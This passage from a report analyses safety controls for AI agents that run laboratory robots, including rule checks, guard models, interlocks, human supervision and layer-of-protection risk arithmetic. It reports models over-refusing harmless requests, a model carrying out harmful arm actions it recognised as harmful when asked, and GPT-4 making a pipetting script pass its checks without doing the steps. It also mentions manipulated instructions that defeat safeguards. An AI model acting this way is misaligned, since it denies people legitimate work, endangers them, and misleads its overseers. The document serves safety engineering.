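The filter doesn't assess whether an experiment makes sense, so a script can stay within every limit and still fire the lasers in a pointless order. The simulator produces a list of settings and times but doesn't model how the light affects the ions. Wang and colleagues chose this narrow scope because they can state a voltage limit exactly and verify it, which they can't do for "a sensible experiment."

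The choice suits an ion trap because, once the agent can't operate the oven or the doser, the main danger is that extreme settings will damage the equipment. A pointless experiment mostly wastes a few hours, and the agent will probably notice from its data that something is wrong.

It would suit the chemistry bench less well, because heating or pouring the wrong liquid can be dangerous even within the equipment's limits. A chemist also can't rely on the agent learning from bad results, because the first one might be a fire. The bench therefore needs checks that cover how the materials behave.

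### Turning written safety rules into checks

Laboratories already have many rules about materials, but these are written for people. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate such rules into a form that a program can enforce. Their example is a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the mixture releases chlorine gas. The model turns this rule into a record with six fields: the type of rule, the substances, the actions it applies to (pour, transfer and mix), the condition to check, the severity and the response. The condition is that the receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance.

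Ordinary code then converts the record into a monitor between the robot's control program and its motors. Before each pour, the monitor looks up both containers and allows, changes or blocks the action. A rule of this form about nitric acid and organic solvents would prevent the waste-bottle accident, which none of the interlocks could do.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that checks a command before any planning begins. A language model first lists the command's hazards, considering the task, the surroundings and the person served. The software then matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, and fixed rules make the decision. SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It asks for help if important information is missing or no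 template fits, and otherwise authorises the command.

An authorised command comes with a task safety contract, which has three kinds of conditions. For recrystallisation on the bench, the contract might contain:

- an invariant, which must hold throughout: the hotplate's surface stays below 150 °C;
- a guard, which must hold before a particular action: the solvent bottle is capped before heating starts;
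- an abort condition, which halts everything: the airflow drops below its minimum.

A solver, a program that tests logical conditions, checks the plan against the contract step by step before the robot moves. A monitor then repeats the checks during the run. Once it halts the robot, the monitor rejects all further actions, so the planning model can't try again.

In both systems, the laboratory may change between the check and the action. Bottle B could be empty when the program checks it and contain acid a minute later. *Safe-SDL* addresses this problem with a method borrowed from databases. The system records the request, locks the equipment and materials involved, simulates the action and tests the result. It then carries out the action and confirms the outcome before releasing the lock. In the paper's example, an agent proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts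 a spike to 300 °C, more than the reactor can handle, so the system rejects the plan and the agent revises it to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

The lock restricts only software, though, so a technician can still pour acid into bottle B by hand. *Safe-SDL* also reports no error rates for the complete framework. The design is reasonable, but no one has measured how many accidents it would prevent.

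### Prompted and enforced rules on the same tasks

Tripathi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a written instruction with an enforced check. They gave four models 50 scenarios that called for dangerous commands to simulated motors, such as a move beyond a motor's range, and the right response was always to refuse. When the safety rules were only in the prompt, 15 of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command, compared with none when five checks in the motor server enforced the same rules.

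The zero is unsurprising, because the scenarios break the rules that the code enforces. The 15 failures are more informative, because all four models were given the rules and together still broke them in about one in 13 trials. Nine of the failures were single moves across more than half of a motor's range. Such a move can be legitimate, but the test included no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how much useful work the checks would block.

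Obi and colleagues did include harmless requests. They compared SafeGate with two language models that had only a prompt and with two earlier rule-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard. The table also includes results from LabGuard comparing two versions of the model that translates the rules, both with monitors running.

| Test | Safeguard | Unsafe | Harmless but blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
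| Motor commands | Rules in the prompt | 15 of 200 | No data | No data |
| Motor commands | Rules in code | 0 of 200 | No data | No data |
| Robot requests | GPT-4o with a prompt | 0 of 100 | 40 of 83 | No data |
| Robot requests | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0 of 100 | 73 of 83 | No data |
| Robot requests | SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 0 of 100 | 6 of 83 | No data |
| Robot requests | SELP | 26 of 100 | 12 of 83 | No data |
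| Robot requests | RoboGuard | 39 of 100 | 21 of 83 | No data |
| Simulated laboratory | LabGuard, untrained translator | 39.5% | 11.3% | 69.7% |
| Simulated laboratory | LabGuard, final translator | 23.8% | 6.2% | 81.2% |

In the robot test, enforcement made no difference to the unsafe requests, since GPT-4o already stopped all 100 with a prompt alone. SafeGate did better on the 83 harmless requests, letting through 77, while the prompted GPT-4o let through 43. But SafeGate was worse at recognising when to ask. It asked for clarification on 28.3% of the ambiguous requests and decided the rest itself, while GPT-4o asked on 91.3%.

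Obi and colleagues developed both SafeGate and the test, so the test may favour their system. RoboGuard's measured performance depended heavily on the test used. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that AI agents write for physical equipment, reports that RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3% in its developers' experiments with manipulated instructions. In a later test by others, it reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 81% to 31%, but another kind still succeeded 94% of the time.

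LabGuard's drop from 39.5% to 23.8% shows the benefit of a better translation, not of monitoring. Yang and colleagues tested monitoring separately by having a weak control program pour a liquid in a scenario meant to cause trouble. With all of LabGuard's safeguards active, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt, and successful pours rose from 10% to 40%. All the success rates in this test are multiples of 10%, which suggests few attempts per condition.

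A check can therefore improve the work as well as restrict it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found the same effect in office-style software tasks, where the check blocked an action that would have silently spoiled the result. But checks can also hinder the work. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested two small models on airline and retail customer service. Enforcement stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the models completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. They recovered after at most 21% of refusals. The Toronto agent generally adjusted after an error message, so stronger models that receive clear messages may recover more often. A laboratory should still measure how often its agent recovers, because an agent that stops halfway may leave a hot flask behind.

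### A check that asks the model

Software limits on a robot's motion do little to prevent hazards that depend on context. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm whose software limited only its speed and range. The instructions included putting a knife in a toy basket. In 15 trials of three such tasks, the model never refused, attempted the harmful action every time, and completed it four times. The motion limits prevented neither the attempts nor the four completed actions.

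Grover then showed the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It answered no to all 15 harmful instructions and yes to all 15 harmless versions. A control program that ran this check first, and didn't start the arm after a "no", would have stopped every harmful trial. With so few trials, the true share of harmful instructions the model would decline could be as low as 80%. Grover tested the question only on recorded images, not in a running system, and didn't test whether a safety reminder in the ordinary prompt would work as well.

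The survey by Li and colleagues includes a similar pattern across seven leading models, which refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when a user asked in text, 25% when they had to write a program for the robot, and 18–19% when they commanded its movements directly. The models can apparently recognize more hazards than they take into account while acting, and a compulsory safety question makes them apply that ability. Such a check is easy to add, but it is only partly an engineering control. Code guarantees that the model is asked and that a "no" stops the arm, but the answer still depends on how well the model recognizes hazards.

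### Errors inside the check

Most of the systems in this section are mixtures of this kind, so where a pre-execution check belongs in the hierarchy depends on who or what wrote its rules. A voltage limit that an engineer types into the ion-trap filter is an engineering control because no model is involved. When a language model extracts the rule, the code enforces it reliably even if the model got it wrong.

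These mistakes can be hard to notice. In one test described by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o translated ordinary language into formal descriptions of planning problems. A planner could solve 94.4% of the descriptions, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original text. When rules came from an unfamiliar source, LabGuard's final translator reproduced a rule's exact condition 23.1% of the time. Some of the other conditions meant the same thing as the originals, and the monitors often worked anyway because identifying the substances and actions a rule covers was often sufficient.

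It also matters when the model runs. LabGuard translates each rule once, before the robot starts, so a chemist can read the result and correct it. Checking a few hundred rules would take perhaps a week. SafeGate's language model analyses every new command, usually with nobody checking. If it finds no hazard in "warm the pet ether", none of SafeGate's rules for rejecting or asking applies, and the command goes ahead. The ion-trap filter, by contrast, blocks anything it has no limits for.

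Even perfectly translated rules miss some hazards. Yang and colleagues built 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 harmless ones. Monitors built from the trained translator's output caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios. Monitors built from rules that people had labelled correctly caught 54, and raised four false alarms. The 16 unsafe scenarios they missed needed checks that LabGuard doesn't have, such as tracking the heat from a reaction. Combining methods can help. The survey by Li and colleagues reports results on 24 liquid-handling protocols, using a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Coded rules alone scored 0.741, language models alone scored 0.789 to 0.909, and a combination scored up to 0.968.

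Simulators also miss some errors. VERID tracks volumes, positions and contents, but it doesn't model how liquids mix. In one of its experiments, an agent diluted dyes in a series of steps, each of which should have transferred half the dye. No problem appeared in the virtual run, but in the real one dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells and about 70% went on to the next step. In another experiment, dye clinging to the inside of the pipette tips added roughly 40% to the amount delivered. These errors were harmless because Delley and colleagues used only food colouring and water, but adding 40% too much of a reactive chemical could be dangerous.

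Li and colleagues found that researchers rarely measure how often a simulated success carries over to the real robot. In one study that did, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. In another, a controller for a robotic endoscope looked promising on recorded data but failed all 16 physical attempts. An agent may also find a way to pass the simulator's checks without doing the task. GPT-4 repeatedly revised a long script for a pipetting robot until it ran without errors, but the final version only worked around the errors and didn't perform the instructed steps.

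Both rules and simulators depend on correct records. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The instrument couldn't distinguish the two, so the automated system recorded a success and continued with the wrong material. The check on the waste bottle could fail in the same way if a technician adds nitric acid by hand and doesn't record it. The laboratory can weigh the bottle before each pour and block the pour if the weight differs from the record. The difference would show that somebody had added something, but not what it was.

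## Combining controls and estimating the remaining risk

A well-run bench would have several controls: a model trained to avoid fires, a check on each plan, a thermal cut-out and a technician in safety glasses. In the 1990s, some chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how much risk remains when several safeguards protect against the same accident.

The analyst takes one accident at a time, defined by its cause and its consequence, and estimates how many times a year the cause occurs. The next step is to multiply this rate by the probability of failure on demand of each safeguard that could stop the accident:

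harm per year = dangerous demands per year × P₁ × P₂ × …

Suppose a pump starts to overfill a tank once in 10 years. An operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in 10, and an interlock on the pump fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes the result as an approximation to the nearest order of magnitude. Bridges and Dowell, who helped originate the method, complain that many users ignore its rules. According to *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011), each layer must be independent of the cause and of the other layers, and capable of stopping the accident in time. The site must also maintain each layer and show that it achieves the claimed failure probability. If the layers aren't independent, the analyst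 can't just multiply their failure probabilities and needs a more detailed method, such as a fault tree, which traces how combinations of failures lead to an accident.

A layer also includes everything that could disable it. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a relief valve, which opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Several companies found that their relief valves failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands. But many of these valves share a pipe with a shutoff valve, which maintenance crews close and sometimes forget to reopen. The shutoff valve was wrongly closed about 1% to 4% of the time, even though it was tagged as sealed open. A committee writing industry guidance therefore set the failure probability of such a relief valve at 10% until the site improves the arrangement or proves that its crews make this mistake less than 0.5% of the time.

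In the same way, a key that lets a technician bypass the bench's thermal cut-out during maintenance would count towards the cut-out's failure probability.

### Limits on credit for people and ordinary controllers

IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industry, lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system, the equipment that runs the process from day to day. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, notes that the system may count at most twice in one scenario. A table from the original textbook on layer of protection analysis (LOPA), published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses a failure probability of 0.1 for an ordinary control system and 0.01 for a relief valve. A plant can't claim any risk reduction from the control system if that system is involved in causing the accident.

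Risk assessors credit human operators with about as much risk reduction as ordinary controllers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in 10. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one time in 100. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* adds that a site claiming more than a tenfold reduction in risk must treat the alarm, the operator and the equipment as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet much stricter requirements.

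Bridges and Clark estimate that an operator fails about 5% of the time under ideal conditions, and they would normally round this up to 10%. Fatigue can multiply error rates by up to 20, which would raise a 5% rate to 100%. A badly managed workload can multiply them by up to 10. Too little work is also a problem because bored people look for distractions.

The standard was written for chemical plants and refineries, but its tenfold limit is a sensible default for a language model, which also lacks the evidence that a safety standard requires. A laboratory that measured a miss rate of 1% might reasonably claim more, but it would then have to defend the number statistically and in writing, as Bridges and colleagues require for any value better than the published data.

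The rule that a protective layer must be independent of the cause is harder for an agent to satisfy. If a chemist asks for something dangerous and the model refuses, the model is acting as a protective layer. But if the model comes up with the dangerous step itself, its caution isn't independent of the cause. It may still notice its mistake on a second look, but a strict analyst wouldn't count that second look as a protective layer.

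### The bench in numbers

The following numbers for the bench are invented. Suppose that 20 times a year a chemist asks for something that would cause an accident if the bench did it, and that the model misses 10% of these dangers. (Gemini 3 Pro did worse in the tests by Sun and colleagues.) Two dangerous requests a year would reach the hardware and, with no other safeguard, cause two accidents.

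The laboratory adds a guard model that also misses 10% of dangers. If the two models' mistakes were independent, both would miss the same danger 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, leaving 0.2 accidents a year. But both may miss a danger because neither recognizes a nickname for a solvent, or because both receive the same blurred image of a label. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more safeguards fail together for the same reason.

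Suppose that 30% of each model's misses have a shared cause. Both models then fail together for that reason on 3% of demands. Each also misses another 7% for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide on 0.07², or about 0.5%, of demands. The remaining rate is

20 × (0.03 + 0.07²) = 0.70 accidents a year,

three and a half times the estimate for independent models. Shared failures account for 0.60 of the 0.70, so a developer who eliminated all of the guard's other mistakes would still leave 0.60 accidents a year. Reducing the shared fraction from 30% to 10% would achieve more, leaving 0.36.

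A laboratory can estimate the overlap by showing both models the same 1,000 staged hazards and counting how many they both miss. It should expect about 10 if the mistakes are independent and about 35 if 30% of them are shared. Without a test like this, the laboratory knows only that the pair can't miss more than either model does alone, which could still mean two accidents a year.

To reduce common-cause failures, HSE recommends using different technologies, physically separating the systems, and avoiding shared power supplies and maintenance procedures. A guard model from another developer, with its own camera, would partly follow this advice. But two language models trained on similar text may still have the same gaps, and a relay differs far more from either model than the models differ from each other. Shared records can also cause common failures, because one missing inventory entry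 leads to errors in the planning model, the guard and any coded check that uses the inventory.

Suppose the laboratory replaces the guard with an interlock that fails once in 100 demands and, for now, that the interlock can stop every kind of accident on the bench. The remaining rate is 20 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02 accidents a year, or one in 50 years. Without the interlock, the model would have to miss only one danger in 1,000 to reach the same rate.

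### Hazards the interlock cannot detect

No real interlock covers every dangerous action. The thermal cut-out, for example, doesn't respond to nitric acid in the waste bottle. A control's coverage is the share of dangerous actions it can detect or block at all, which is separate from how reliably it works when it applies.

Suppose the bench's interlocks cover 60% of the dangerous demands, or 12 of the 20. The covered demands lead to 12 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.012 accidents a year. For the other eight, only the model's caution stands between the request and the accident, so they lead to 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. The total is 0.81, about one accident every 15 months. In general,

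remaining rate = f × m × (1 − c(1 − q))

where f is the number of dangerous demands a year, m the model's miss rate, c the coverage and q the interlock's probability of failure on demand. The table shows how the result changes with each of these.

| Arrangement | Accidents a year |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.0 |
| Model and guard model, 30% of misses shared | 0.70 |
| Model and interlock, 100% coverage | 0.02 |
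| Model and interlock, 60% coverage | 0.81 |
| 60% coverage, interlock ten times as reliable | 0.80 |
| 60% coverage, model misses half as many dangers | 0.41 |
| 80% coverage, original model and interlock | 0.42 |
| 60% coverage, guard model added | 0.28 |
| 60% coverage, model that recognises no dangers | 8.1 |

A better interlock would barely reduce the accident rate here, because nearly all the remaining accidents involve hazards it can't detect. Halving the model's misses would halve the rate, as would raising coverage from 60% to 80%.

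This weakens the case for relying almost entirely on outside controls for safety. With only the interlock, at 60% coverage, and a model that recognises no dangers, the bench would have eight accidents a year, compared with two if it relied on the model's caution alone.

But the model's miss rate may not stay at 10%. If an update or a hidden instruction in a data sheet raised it to 50%, the total would rise from 0.81 to about 4.1 accidents a year. Accidents of the kinds the interlock covers would rise to only 0.06 a year, and to 0.12 if the model missed every hazard. An interlock therefore limits the harm from covered hazards no matter how often the model fails, which is a good reason to use one wherever it can work, however reliable the model seems.

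The formula also assumes that the model misses covered and uncovered hazards equally often, which is probably too optimistic. The general-purpose models that Choi and colleagues tested often missed contamination and chemical exposure, which a thermal cut-out doesn't detect either. Suppose the model misses 5% of the covered hazards and 17.5% of the others. Its average over the 20 demands is still 10%, but the bench now has 12 × 0.05 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.175 = 1.41 accidents a year instead of 0.81. In the worst case, all of the model's misses involve uncovered hazards, so the interlock prevents no accidents and the rate rises to 2.0 a year. An average miss rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a laboratory should test the model separately on the hazards that its interlocks don't cover.

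Removing a hazard reduces f, the number of demands. If keeping acid waste out of the arm's reach eliminated six of the eight uncovered demands, the rate would fall from 0.81 to 0.21 without any change to the model or the interlock. HSE similarly says that even a highly reliable protective system in a chemical plant doesn't remove the need to consider inherently safer designs.

The three-stage architecture of Bensalem and colleagues needs a different calculation because its checks on the plan, the surroundings and the motion each deal with a different kind of danger. The agent is safe only if all three succeed. If the plan check succeeds in 99% of runs, the surroundings check in 99% of those, and the motion check in 99% of what remains, the probability that a run is safe is 0.99³, or about 97%. This calculation doesn't assume independence, because each figure is conditional on the earlier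 checks having succeeded. These figures are hard to estimate from real runs, which influence one another, and Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Approval requests and remote supervision

A person can approve the agent's plans in advance, or watch the bench and stop the agent when something goes wrong. Many laboratories would probably treat either as a strong safeguard, but process engineers apply a stricter standard.

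Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, set out when a person's response to an alarm can count as an independent protection layer (IPL). They accept a failure probability of 0.1 without further calculation only under four conditions:

- The person has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act.
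- The person has explicit criteria and instructions.
- The response doesn't need several people.
- The person can see whether the action is working.

A technician could meet these conditions for a water bath that is slowly running dry and has a low-level alarm, but nobody could meet them for the waste bottle, because the arm can tilt the flask in seconds.

Approving a plan in advance removes the time pressure, but the question "Approve this plan?" alone gives the reviewer no criteria. It would be better to ask the reviewer to read the label on waste bottle B and confirm that the bottle contains no acid.

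Controls may also fail to be independent. Bridges and colleagues don't count people as safeguards against their own errors, because the cause, such as fatigue or a gap in knowledge, is probably still there. A chemist who types a dangerous request and then approves the resulting plan therefore adds no independent layer of protection. Bridges and Clark extend the rule to colleagues and supervisors, because people who work together soon come to trust each other. If one chemist writes the request, a colleague in the same group approves it, and a technician watches the run, a strict analyst would give no credit for the approval or the watching.

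This seems too strict for a laboratory where the reviewer does look for mistakes. Bridges and Clark allow an exception for reviewers who share no staff with the group they check, have an incentive to report errors, and can show from audits that they report them.

The number of requests also affects the reviewer's attention. If the agent asks for approval 50 times a day, 250 days a year, only two of the 12,500 plans contain a danger that the model missed, which is too few to keep the reviewer alert.

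The laboratory can ask for approval less often by reserving human review for the hazards that its interlocks can't detect, where review is most valuable. If the model asks only when it suspects a danger, the reviewer won't see the dangers that the model doesn't recognise. A coded rule avoids this, for example by requiring approval for every transfer into a waste bottle. That might mean one request a day, which a chemist has time to check properly. If such transfers accounted for all eight uncovered demands and an independent reviewer caught 90% of the model's misses, the bench's accident rate would fall from 0.81 to 0.09. A reviewer who caught only half would reduce it to 0.41.

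Remote supervision has other weaknesses. According to a presentation by HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), an operator isn't an independent layer if they rely on the ordinary control system's sensor, act through equipment that belongs to another layer, or have other demands on their time. A remote supervisor who watches the agent's own camera feed, stops the arm through its ordinary controller and looks after five other benches has all three problems. A separate camera and a separate stop circuit would solve the first two.

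### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving the car, a modified Volvo, while an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually detailed account of how several layers of control failed at once.

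The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software didn't determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

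The car still didn't brake. Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in an emergency while the operator took control, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software didn't alert the operator when that second began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

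The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system worked when a person was driving, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the computer drove. Volvo and Uber explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and the car either avoided it or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on, so the two systems could have worked together.

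The factory brakes would probably have helped, because they didn't depend on the driving software's classification of the woman. But they also had to recognise a pedestrian and could have made a mistake, so they were not a simple interlock. With the brakes switched off, the last layer was a person whose attention the automation tended to weaken.

The NTSB cites research from settings including air traffic control and simulated industrial monitoring, which consistently finds that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. They are worse at detecting failures when the system rarely fails. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times with the computer driving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for inadequate oversight and for doing too little about the known risk of complacency.

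An analyst therefore can't measure a supervisor's failure rate once and multiply it by the miss rate of every later model. Suppose a supervisor at the bench overlooks 30% of the dangers that a model with a 10% miss rate lets through. That leaves 20 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6 accidents a year. A new model misses only 2%, but the supervisor now hardly ever sees anything go wrong and overlooks 90% of the dangers it lets through. That leaves 20 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.36 accidents a year. The model's miss rate has fallen by 80%, but the accident rate has fallen by only 40%. These numbers are also invented, but the effect is real enough that a laboratory should test its supervisors again after upgrading the model, for example by staging harmless failures.

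About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Under the strict LOPA rule, two colleagues in the same car would count as only one layer, but NTSB considered the removal of the second operator a real loss, partly because a colleague reminds the driver to pay attention. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber later restored the second operator and added a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. A laboratory could monitor a supervisor in a similar way, though the system could detect only whether the supervisor is looking at the screen, not whether they understand what is on it.

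### Training and protective equipment

Uber's operator had completed a three-week training course and several refresher classes, and the company had rewarded her for her performance a few months earlier. LOPA treats training as a condition for crediting a person's response, not as a separate layer. When a site relies on its own drills as evidence, Bridges and Clark expect each person to practise the response about once a year, and the site has to record how often people succeed and how long they take. The technician at the bench should therefore practise pressing the stop and moving away from a burning flask, since a lecture on the dangers of solvents wouldn't justify any number in the calculation.

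Protective equipment belongs in a different part of the calculation because it reduces the share of accidents that injure someone, not the number of accidents. Suppose the technician wears a flame-resistant coat and safety glasses 80% of the time, and wearing them prevents 70% of the injuries that would otherwise occur. The equipment then prevents 56% of injuries overall. If every accident would injure an unprotected technician, 0.81 accidents a year would cause 0.36 injuries. Wearing the equipment all the time would reduce this to 0.24. The Norwegian employer of metalworkers achieved this kind of improvement by threatening dismissal.

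The calculation also shows that protective equipment, despite its low rank in the hierarchy, protects against some hazards that both the model and the interlock miss. Safety glasses, for example, protect against a splash whether it comes from boiling solvent or from the waste bottle, and they don't depend on the software. But they protect only the wearer, and they do little against toxic gas or an explosion.

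Bridges and colleagues warn against reducing the number further by multiplying it by the share of the day that the technician spends near the bench, because estimates of this kind have usually proved wrong in real disasters. People tend to be present when something goes wrong, often because they caused it or came to investigate. In one accident, two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers had gathered to work on the problem. Similarly, a technician is likely to walk over to the bench when the agent reports something strange.

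### How far to trust the result

After an explosion and fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, operators of similar sites sent layers of protection analysis (LOPA) studies to the Health and Safety Executive. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of these studies in detail. Most used some data that were unsuitable or highly uncertain, and some handled dependencies between causes and safeguards inconsistently. Human error dominated several of the estimates in every study, but most of the analysts had not tested how different inputs would change the result.

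Increasing the model's miss rate from 10% to the 22.9% measured for Gemini 3 Pro raises the bench's estimated accidents from 0.81 to 1.9 a year. Reducing coverage from 60% to 40% instead raises them to 1.2. These estimates are rough, but they show that the laboratory needs to measure the miss rate and coverage more than the interlock's failure rate.

Varying the inputs would not have helped with Buncefield itself. The accident began when a petrol tank overflowed, and Bridges and colleagues believe that most analysts would have expected a pool of burning petrol inside the containment wall, since petrol was thought not to explode easily. Safeguards that now seem necessary would have seemed excessive to them.

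*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers consider methods based on component failures or probabilities unsuitable for complex systems that include AI, because harm can occur even when every component behaves as intended. Barrett and colleagues prefer System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts start from the losses to avoid, map what controls what, and look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances.

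They are concerned with people losing control of AI systems in general, rather than with laboratory accidents, but the crash in Tempe supports their point. The car's computer reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and it delayed braking because Uber had designed it to. In the bench calculation, a case like this lowers the coverage c and leaves the interlock's failure probability q unchanged. The method can include such a case only if somebody has thought of it, because a hazard that nobody has identified isn't among the 20 demands. It makes sense to use a method like STPA to look for hazards and LOPA to compare ways of dealing with them.

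The laboratory can gradually replace the invented numbers with real ones by recording near misses. Bridges and colleagues think companies should record between 20 and 100 near misses for every loss, while the industry's actual ratio is about two. Every trip of the bench's cut-out is a near miss, because a dangerous command got past the model. With the invented numbers, the interlocks should trip 20 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.2 times a year. If they trip six times in the first year, chance is an unlikely explanation. Either chemists are making more dangerous requests than the laboratory assumed or the model is missing a larger share of them. If the same is true of the hazards that the interlocks can't detect, the laboratory should expect about four accidents a year from those hazards instead of the 0.8 it estimated.
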